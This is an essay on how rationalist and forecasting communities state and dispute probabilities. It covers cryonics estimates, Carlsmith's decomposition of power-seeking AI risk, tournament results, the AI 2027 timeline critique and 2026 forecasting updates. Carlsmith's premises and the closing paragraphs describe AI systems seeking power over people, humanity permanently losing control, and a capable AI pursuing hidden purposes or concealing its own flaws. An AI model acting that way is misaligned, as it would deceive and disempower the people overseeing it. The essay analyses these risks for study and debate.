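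Open Philanthropy wrote in *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that near-complete explanation was right for GiveWell, which exists to advise the public, but not for Open Philanthropy itself. Karnofsky wrote in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* (2017) that his thinking on the subject had changed a lot over time.

In 2023 two LessWrong posts proposed general rules for discussion. Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* asked writers, among other things, to separate what they had observed from what they inferred, to make clear roughly how confident they were, and to make claims that could be proved false or admit that they weren't doing so. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, responded with his own list, *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*. He put truth-seeking first and warned against winning arguments with "symmetric weapons", which work as well for a false position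 as for a true one.

Some members objected to the whole exercise. One compared Sabien's post to a sign put up in a shared garden without asking, which newcomers would take for the rules. *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"* argues that the laws of probability govern any discussion that makes progress, just as physics governs every motor, so rationalists no more have their own kind of discourse than physicists have their own kind of motor. That is true, but people who build motors still use checklists, because they can understand the physics and still forget a part.

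### A bare claim rewritten

The claim "cryonics has a 5 per cent chance" leaves out what counts as success, who the customer is and where the figure comes from. A writer following Muehlhauser's advice might begin by saying that someone who signs up today has about a 5 per cent chance of living again, in a body or as an emulation, with most of their long-term memories. The figures below are invented for illustration, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

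| Step | Chance | Support | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team reaches the person in time and does its work well | 60% | Old case records, in which 68% of patients with known histories had waited under two hours | Recent records with longer or shorter delays |
| The brain keeps most long-term memories | 35% | The 2025 survey of neuroscientists, whose median was 41% for *some* memories after a perfect procedure | An animal that remembers its training after whole-brain vitrification and rewarming |
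| Civilisation and the storage company last long enough | 50% | A guess | The failure of a large provider |
| People develop the technology for revival | 60% | A guess | A working emulation of a mouse |
| Someone uses it, and the new life is worth living | 80% | A guess | Laws for or against revival |

The product is

0.6 × 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.05.

The writer would add that three of the five figures are guesses, that a careful estimate anywhere from 0.5 to 15 per cent would not be surprising, and that preservation is the step most open to new evidence.

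The answer is still 5 per cent, but a reader can now check and dispute the figures behind it, which the bare claim did not allow. Even certainty about preservation would raise the total only to about 14 per cent. Someone with Kaufman's threshold of 1 in 33 should decide against signing up if the figure for preservation falls below about 21 per cent. Many of the neuroscientists in the survey gave answers near 10 per cent, so a person who finds that group more convincing has a reason not to sign up. A critic can also object that 35 per cent is too generous, because the survey asked about some memories, not most.

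### How much the disputes had to do with it

PredictionBook came before the quarrels of 2010 to 2012, so it cannot have resulted from them. Yudkowsky's 2005 essay on calibration is a more likely source. The habit of separating one's own impression of the evidence from the belief one reaches after allowing for other people's views also predates them. It goes back at least to a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias by the computer scientist Hal Finney, where Yudkowsky and Salamon were among the commenters.

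The epistemic status appeared during the quarrels, but muflax attributed it to his own changes of mind, and Branwen took his scale from the intelligence services. Neither man's explanation mentions the Institute. Double crux is linked to the Institute through Salamon, who had helped make its case and later worked on the method. But Sabien presents double crux as a remedy for disagreement in general, and his handbook chapter traces its ideas to psychology and to Aumann's agreement theorem, a 1976 result about when rational people can disagree.

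Muehlhauser, the Institute's former director, is the strongest case. In 2012 he conceded that the Institute had not answered some of Karnofsky's points in clear argumentative writing, and five years later, at the organisation Karnofsky led, he published advice on how to write that way. The experience probably taught him something, but he doesn't mention it. His model is GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has 125 endnotes, a table of sources with archived copies and a list of open questions. GiveWell was already publishing its own mistakes when Sinick held it up as an example in 2010. The standard was therefore older than the quarrel, and Muehlhauser most likely adopted Karnofsky's habits.

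Academic research on forecasting was a separate influence. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published the results of two decades spent scoring political experts' forecasts, and from 2011 he and Barbara Mellers ran a team in a forecasting tournament funded by the American intelligence agencies. Their work gave people who already liked numerical forecasts much better evidence for using them than LessWrong had provided.

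### Whether the habits make anyone more accurate

The tournament provides the best evidence. Volunteers randomly assigned to about an hour of training in probability had Brier scores 6 to 11 per cent better than untrained volunteers each year. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues later rounded nearly 900,000 of the tournament's forecasts to the few grades that words such as "likely" and "unlikely" can express. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, which counts against Branwen's eight terms and in favour of percentages.

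Words also mean different things to different readers. In 1961 the American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The adviser who wrote that phrase said later that he had meant 25 per cent. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked people in a workshop what "fair chance" meant, their answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, with a median of 60.

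These results cover questions that could be scored within about a year, not one-off events decades away. One PredictionBook user who had made more than 1,100 predictions had noticed no particular differences in how well he did across subjects. This is mildly encouraging, but only about 240 of his predictions had come due. There seems to be no comparable trial of status notes or double crux. CFAR based its claim that even fumbling attempts at double crux help on its own impressions, and it asked readers to send in anecdotes.

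People can also be misled by numbers that are given honestly. Suppose Adam gives a claim a probability of 80 per cent, and Beatrice and Charlie each give it 40. The average is 53. But if Beatrice first adjusts for Adam's view and says 60, a listener who averages the three stated numbers gets 60, which counts Adam's view one and a half times. Finney's distinction solves this if people say which kind of number they are giving.

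The complaint that figures make guesses look rigorous is harder to answer. In another report, Muehlhauser gave probabilities that various animals are conscious, and wrote beside them that he had little reason to think his judgements on the subject were well calibrated. A careful reader will take that warning seriously, but tables circulate more widely than the text around them, and people who see only the table will miss it. Yudkowsky made this objection to invented figures in 2008, and a better disclaimer does not resolve it.

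### MIRI stops publishing by default

MIRI moved in the opposite direction in November 2018. Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor, announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares's main worry was that work on making AI safe might also make it more powerful. Interval arithmetic carries no such risk, because it tracks the rounding errors in a calculation but does not speed it up. Probability theory, by contrast, cannot itself recognise a picture of a cat but helped people invent systems that can. Nobody can tell in advance which kind a new idea will be. He added that researchers had been avoiding ideas they might regret publishing, and that they reported thinking more freely in private. Privacy would also save them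 the time spent explaining half-finished work to outsiders.

He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and show donors that its work deserved support, and he expected these difficulties to be substantial. He also told readers that he was trying to convey "what I believe, but not necessarily why". The phrase echoes, probably unintentionally, the title Yudkowsky had used against Hanson ten years earlier. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called MIRI the first prominent group of its kind to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment was useful, if only because others could learn from the consequences.

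The policy is easier to defend than the demands of 2010 suggest. Kruel and Goertzel had asked for the argument that AI is dangerous. MIRI had since published that argument, and readers can judge it without the unpublished mathematics. *On MIRI's new research directions*, a reader's response, said the gain in focus alone was reason enough for the policy. But donors who wanted to know whether the research was any good had to rely on their opinion of the people doing it, as Karnofsky had in 2011.

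MIRI reported at the end of 2020 that the new research had largely failed, and began to scale back its alignment work around then. Without seeing the results, outsiders cannot tell whether secrecy hurt the work or the problem was too hard. Soares had written in 2018 that MIRI's aim was research and not outreach. By the time of its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI's top priority was broad public communication and policy change, which require an organisation to give its reasons in public.

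### Who vouches for the text

All these habits depend on the person who signs a text having done the thinking. By 2025 readers could no longer safely assume this, because large language models (LLMs) could produce a fluent argument, with steps, sources and a stated confidence, for anyone who asked. *LLM Acceptable Use Policy*, a proposal on Branwen's site, compared pasted chatbot text to spam and called for moderators to ban it.

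On 24 March 2025 LessWrong adopted a similar policy. First-time writers could not use AI text. Established members could use it if they added significant value, left out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. Members could also put raw AI text in a labelled, collapsible section. The moderators made one exception for AI agents, which could post without a human partner if they had little-known information and had thought through why publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

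The moderators had also forbidden the typical style of an AI assistant. They later admitted that this amounted to a ban, which they enforced mostly consistently on new members and very inconsistently on everyone else. In early 2026 LessWrong replaced the policy. Text that a model has written or substantially edited must now go in a marked block that names the model, even if a person has since revised it. Light editing is exempt, as are facts and arguments that a writer finds with a model's help and puts in their own words. The site's software scans posts and rejects those with too much unmarked AI text.

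The argument behind the change comes from *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. People read each other's words partly to learn what is in the writer's mind, and a model's text does not carry that information. The moderators argued more practically that a reader who asks why an author is so confident of a claim isn't helped by hearing that the author didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't that confident. Models often add or remove qualifiers when they polish a draft, so they can change the level of confidence that status notes and stated probabilities are meant to convey.

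Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, dictates drafts, has a model tidy them and then edits the result. He complained that putting the result in a marked block would make readers dismiss his work as slop, and offered instead to state that he stood by every word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, answered that he did not trust people to judge this correctly, since even respected members had claimed to endorse text that they turned out not to endorse. The moderators accepted that Nanda's own posts were fine but disagreed among themselves. One thought false "I" statements mattered less than the implied promise that every sentence was worth reading.

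The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, had tried asking authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed unnecessarily, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had substantially edited and endorsed it. On 3 July 2026 the forum switched to automatic labels, from "Partly AI-written" upwards, based on a detection program's score. The score estimates whether a person or an AI chose the words, not whether the author believes or could defend them, so someone can copy out a bad argument by hand without getting a label.

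## Published probabilities of AI catastrophe and their critics, 2014 to 2026

Muehlhauser advised writers to say how confident they are in each major claim. In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, did this for the whole argument about AI risk. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made the argument at book length in 2014, but without giving an overall probability. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises, assigned each a probability and multiplied them, as Hanson and Kaufman had done for cryonics.

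### Six premises and 5 per cent

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises hold, and the last column gives the running product.

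| Carlsmith's premise, for the years up to 2070 | Chance | Chance so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
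| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By an existential catastrophe he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen even if many people survived.

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He thought it would be very hard to make an AI safe in every situation, because machine learning selects systems for measurable performance without directly controlling their goals. But he put the third premise at only 40 per cent, since a system needs to behave well only in the situations it meets, and ordinary testing should expose many failures. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, but far less severe than all of humanity losing power to AI, and that people would probably respond to smaller disasters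 first.

This is close to what Kruel and Goertzel had asked for in 2010. Carlsmith's argument also does not depend on a sudden takeoff, a premise Goertzel had doubted. A reader who disagrees can change any of the numbers and see how the total changes. For example, raising both 40 per cent estimates to 80 takes the total from 5 to about 21 per cent.

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable and subjective. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. Small changes to the premises can produce this wide range because the six probabilities are multiplied together. Six premises with a geometric mean of 46 per cent multiply to 1 per cent, and six with a geometric mean of 86 per cent multiply to 40 per cent. The geometric mean of Carlsmith's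 own premises was 61 per cent.

He also suspected that people who picture the future in this much detail are usually wrong, and admitted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent. He did not say in the note which premises had changed, so readers could no longer see how he had calculated the number.

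### The multiple-stage fallacy

Cryonics supporters had complained since 2012 that long lists of steps make anything look unlikely. In 2016 Yudkowsky gave the complaint a name in *The multiple stage fallacy*. His example was the election analyst Nate Silver, who had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. At 50 per cent each, Trump's chance of passing all six was 1.6 per cent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74 per cent.

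Yudkowsky's main point was that each probability must be conditional on the earlier stages. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10 per cent chance. Beforehand, the chance of passing any given stage is 50 per cent. But a strong candidate is 6,561 times as likely as a weak one to pass the first four stages. A candidate who has passed them is therefore almost certainly strong, and has about an 81 per cent chance of passing the last two.

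Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start, since the nomination surprised many people. His mistake was in the chance he would have given Trump after four successes.

Carlsmith discussed this criticism before giving his numbers. He listed three dangers: people may fail to imagine the earlier premises coming true, they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. As a check, he restated the argument with fewer premises and as a list of reasons why things might go well. He admitted that this did not help much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of his six premises. Since some catastrophes would not fit these premises, he treated 5 per cent as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

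In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI called Carlsmith's report clear and well-reasoned. He agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but considered that number much too low.

The fallacy could matter for the fifth premise, which applies only to a world in which people have strong reasons to build these systems, safe ones are much harder to build, and unsafe ones have already done $1 trillion of damage. People in that world have ignored or mishandled a series of warnings. Someone who pictures it vividly may well put the chance that people lose control completely above 40 per cent. Carlsmith wrote that such a situation would be "looking dire", so he had not simply forgotten the condition. He and Soares could both accept the rule about conditional probabilities and still disagree about what would happen in that world.

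The second premise of Carlsmith's report gives an 80 per cent chance that there will be incentives to build systems with all three properties at once. Most of the remaining 20 per cent covers the possibility that collections of specialised programs would do the work instead. One later critic misread the premise as giving only an 80 per cent chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents, and mocked the report for it.

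The name "multiple stage fallacy" can mislead, because dividing an argument into stages is not a mistake. Jeff Kaufman, who discussed the fallacy in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), had asked for conditional probabilities in his cryonics lists since 2011. As Carlsmith pointed out, an argument with very few premises can hide how many conditions must be met, and some events do depend on many.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error. Someone who lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 5 per cent chance gets a total of 40 per cent. If the true figure for each route is 1 per cent, the total should be under 10 per cent. People are as reluctant to write "0.1 per cent" as "99.9 per cent", so a long list of dangers can inflate the total, just as a long list of requirements can shrink it. The Institute's defenders had relied on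 lists of dangers in 2010.

### A tournament to settle the numbers

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether better forecasters, or more discussion, would produce an agreed figure. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They forecast and debated in four stages, and could win money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

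The AI experts and superforecasters did not converge, although Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says they were supposed to, since the experts had the knowledge and the superforecasters had the forecasting skill. The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. FRI reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

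FRI then tried something close to double crux with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. According to the FRI abstract, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Many of their disagreements came from broader views of how the world works, not from anything specific to AI.

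By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers, and FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated how fast language models would improve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, but FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the superforecasters did worse. According to the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI advances that happened, while experts had given them 24.6 per cent.

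For a single event that happens, a forecast of 9.7 per cent has a Brier score of 0.82 and one of 24.6 per cent scores 0.57. A forecast of 50 per cent, made with no knowledge of the subject, would have scored 0.25. But averaging only over advances that happened favours forecasters who give high probabilities. Someone who gave every conceivable advance 90 per cent would appear the most accurate, because the average leaves out the advances that never happened.

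The results still weaken one reason for preferring the lower extinction figure. If superforecasters thought disaster unlikely partly because they expected slow progress, they should now raise their estimates, but better test scores give them little reason to do so if they thought people would keep control of even very capable AI.

### Narayanan and Kapoor against the numbers

Scott Alexander, who had defended probabilities for one-off events since 2010, returned to the subject in an essay in early 2024. He argued that a probability does not have to show how much the person giving it knows. A coin known to be fair has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone has biased in an unknown direction. The two estimates are equally useful for betting on the next toss, although the first rests on more knowledge.

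The difference appears once evidence arrives. Suppose the biased coin lands on its favoured side 90 per cent of the time. After a single head, the chance that the next toss is also a head is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

while the fair coin stays at 50 however many heads come up. A person deciding whether to act now or wait for more evidence needs to know which kind of 50 per cent they have.

That summer the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such numbers for AI. They largely agreed with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability for a unique event. But they questioned the justification for these estimates, since a government that restricts what people may do has to explain why. They saw only three ways for a forecaster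 to supply that explanation.

The first way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Nothing similar has happened with AI, and animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are not evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics relates an asteroid's size to the damage it does. Nobody has such a theory for technology and politics. The remaining way is to use judgement, which they called feelings dressed up as numbers, and judgements in the tournament differed widely.

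Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a good record cannot make up for a missing explanation when the forecast concerns a rare disaster, because no record can show who is good at estimating such risks. They imagined one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If the questions cover all probabilities evenly, the two forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and even then the scores are almost the same. They calculated that telling the two forecasters apart would take on the order of a hundred million questions with a logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

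Those figures depend on the mix of questions. A test of only one-in-a-million events would reveal the cautious forecaster's error much sooner. If 300 independent events each had a 1 per cent chance, at least one would happen about 95 per cent of the time, so it would already be suspicious if none did. The error can therefore be detected, contrary to what they wrote. But someone who passes this test on floods and plane crashes may still be very bad at forecasting AI, so the first objection still holds.

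They also suspected that published figures were too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high number had become a sign of commitment. Some scoring rules also give an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages people to err upwards.

Readers also misinterpret the probabilities. Lina Khan, then chair of the American Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would have used the word only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

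If a $10 billion programme reduced the risk of extinction by a tenth, then with 8 billion people alive it would cost about $420 per expected life saved on the AI experts' median estimate, and about $3,300 on the superforecasters'. Most governments would consider either a bargain. Even the superforecasters' lower estimate would therefore justify a great deal of spending if officials took it literally, though it has no more method behind it than the experts' estimate.

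Narayanan and Kapoor then advised governments against restricting AI development because they thought restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader asked how they could know that if nobody could estimate the risk. They had anticipated part of this objection by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. This political principle is defensible, but it is not evidence that restrictions would increase the risk. Their other recommendation, to choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risks, does not depend on that claim.

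Another reader raised a problem that also applies to Carlsmith. An estimate of the chance of disaster has to assume something about what people will do to prevent it. For asteroids, one can first work out the risk if nobody acts, but AI has no such baseline because companies try to make their products controllable as a normal part of building them.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available. However, he tells officials they do not have to ask for these guesses as probabilities, and recommends other ways of expressing uncertainty.

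### Yudkowsky keeps to the argument

Yudkowsky advised against invented probabilities in 2008, and his later writing mostly followed that advice. In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They made the case through argument, analogy and a fictional story rather than by multiplying probabilities.

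The book's advantage over Carlsmith's table is that a critic cannot dismiss it by slightly lowering six numbers and has to say which part of the reasoning fails. Its claim is also conditional, so it does not depend on when or whether someone builds the machine.

But read plainly, "everyone dies" puts the chance of disaster, given superintelligence, close to 100 per cent. Most of the forecasters in the tournament would have rejected that figure, even if they accepted much of the reasoning. A reader who finds each part of the book plausible but not certain can't tell from the title how confident to be in the conclusion. The book calls for an international halt to this kind of AI development, and for many people, support for such a drastic measure would depend on whether the risk is 30 or 99 per cent.

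### "AI 2027" and its curves

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027" in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and becomes superintelligent. Whether the AI then kills everyone depends on what governments do. Scott Alexander wrote much of the prose. The group also published its methods and simulation code so outsiders could inspect the model as well as the conclusion.

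Most of the team expected events to move more slowly than in the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 and that other members' estimates ranged up to the early 2030s. It says readers might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". FutureSearch, which contributed to the forecasts, expected the developments to come much later, because real experiments take weeks or years and programmers need to know a great deal about their organisation.

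The simplest version of the model predicts when AI will become a superhuman coder. It starts from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The model's initial horizon is 15 minutes at 80 per cent success, and it first doubles after 4.5 months. In about 40 per cent of simulations, each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

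A computational physicist who writes as titotal worked out what this implies. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal adds up the shrinking intervals. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed 45 months. After 45 months the time horizon is infinite, whatever its starting value. A reader started the simulation with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most common date for superhuman coding was still the middle of 2026.

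The curve also makes the choice of target matter very little. One forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months, and another, Eli Lifland, thought 10 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, those targets are about 10 and 16 doublings away. AI would reach them after 45 and 73 months if the doubling time stayed constant. With the curve's shrinking doubling time, it would reach them after 29 and 37 months, so an eighty-fold difference between the targets changes the forecast by eight months.

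The project had offered some reasons for this kind of curve. For example, going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. But titotal found no good argument for this particular curve, or for 10 per cent, which the original model treated as exact. The assumed speed-up from AI's help with research was also inconsistent. When projected backwards, it implied that progress was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated 3 to 30 per cent.

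Two of titotal's findings were about presentation. A graph that Alexander had shared as the project's prediction did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it was not representative. The team described fitting a curve to scores on a research test as part of its preferred method, but the code never used the fit. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead, which Lifland said the fit had informed.

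To show how little the data could decide, titotal drew six curves through METR's 11 points, with a plausible story for each.

| Assumption about the trend | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The project's own fast curve | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The rapid growth of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
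| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | never | never |

The AI Futures Project paid titotal a $500 bounty for the corrections but rejected most of the criticism. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* compares the work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help people prepare without predicting the war exactly. It argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that using both is better than using vibes alone.

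That is Alexander's old argument for made-up statistics, and it has the same limit. A model is a useful check on forecasters' intuition only if its results can differ from that intuition. When the forecasters choose the curve, the target and the date at which a test is passed, the output may just restate what they already believed. Publishing the code let an outsider discover this in his spare time, which nobody could have done with the Institute's reasoning in 2010.

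Lifland's revised model, released while titotal was finishing the critique, treated the 10 per cent as uncertain and moved his median for a superhuman coder to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a similar milestone, earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. It said that nobody knew which horizon to aim for and that disagreements about the shape of the curve led to vastly different predictions, which had been two of titotal's main points. It also added estimates based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

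Published models have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra that compared AI with the computing power of the brain. A 2023 revision of her model moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043, and Alexander thought even 2043 now felt late.

### The November 2026 update

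On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI. Lifland's earlier median for this milestone had been about 2030. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

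Their main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days before. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that help from AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of their 2025 story. They then tried several ways of projecting that figure forward.

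| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These four results agree fairly well, but they are not all independent. Several rely on Anthropic's figures or on METR's reading of them, so one mistake there would shift those results together.

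The last method, discarding the runs that failed to predict what happened, is the most awkward. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. When something that unlikely happens, the model may be wrong. If a rival model had given the same event a 40 per cent chance, the evidence would favour the rival by at least ten to one. Discarding the failed runs still keeps every assumption that the surviving runs share. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

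The surprise also depends on METR's central figure. If the true pace was 1.3 times the old one and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to only about 1.24 times the old one. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but outsiders could not narrow the range because Anthropic had removed the most important evidence from the published report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the material was proprietary and could help competitors. Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

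In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares test results with what AI does in daily work, using figures from Google and OpenAI to argue that the forecasts were badly wrong. He found that AI could handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 per cent success, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards. The 2025 scenario had projected tasks more than a hundred times longer. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

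If horizons double every 4.5 months, AI would close the hundredfold gap in two and a half years, so the gap matters less than its size suggests. Naam also claims that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This claim is more damaging, because the gap would keep widening at the slower rate. Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, but METR's estimate also rests on a short period.

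The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought people had overreacted to the report and should already have expected its findings. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and advised against any plan that depends on one arriving, or not arriving, that soon.

### The doubts of 2010 against events

When Kruel questioned whether intelligence far above the human level was possible, Branwen could offer him only a chess program. Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the 500 top open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing on each. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that people had failed to prove since 1859. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude then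 helped reduce the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000.

| Doubt in 2010 | By December 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| AI may never go far beyond people outside narrow games (Kruel) | General-purpose systems solve problems that the best mathematicians could not | Whether they can do the same in politics, strategy or persuasion |
| Self-improvement may soon run out, or wait on slow experiments (Kruel's commenters) | METR estimates that AI has already sped up research at one company | Whether each gain makes the next one easier |
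| A hard takeoff is very unlikely before AI plainly matches a highly intelligent person (Goertzel) | None came before that point | Whether one comes after it |
| An AI without a proof of safety may still respect people (Goertzel) | Companies sell such systems, and people remain in control | Whether that lasts as the systems become more capable |

The first row comes closest to being settled. Original mathematics is not a narrow game with fixed moves, and it is now hard to argue that machines only recombine what people already know. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof line by line, which gives the system clear feedback on each attempt without waiting for a laboratory. The proof is therefore weak evidence on whether slow experiments will hold back an intelligence explosion. METR's report addresses that objection directly, but readers cannot see the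 analysis of bottlenecks.

The proof also doesn't show what Claude would do with power. People could accept the result without trusting Claude, because the checker would have rejected any false step, whatever the reason for it. Most of the tasks in Carlsmith's argument have no such checker, so a business plan or a military strategy can look excellent to the people who approve it and still serve some other purpose.

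His table shows how much of the argument that leaves. His first two premises, that people can build capable AI agents and have strong reasons to, look far safer than in 2021. Setting both to 100 per cent and keeping his other numbers gives

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10,

about twice his original total. The rest depends on whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look safe, and on whether people would stop the unsafe ones in time. More capable AI could push either answer in both directions, since a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might help researchers find hidden flaws in other systems, or be better at hiding its own.
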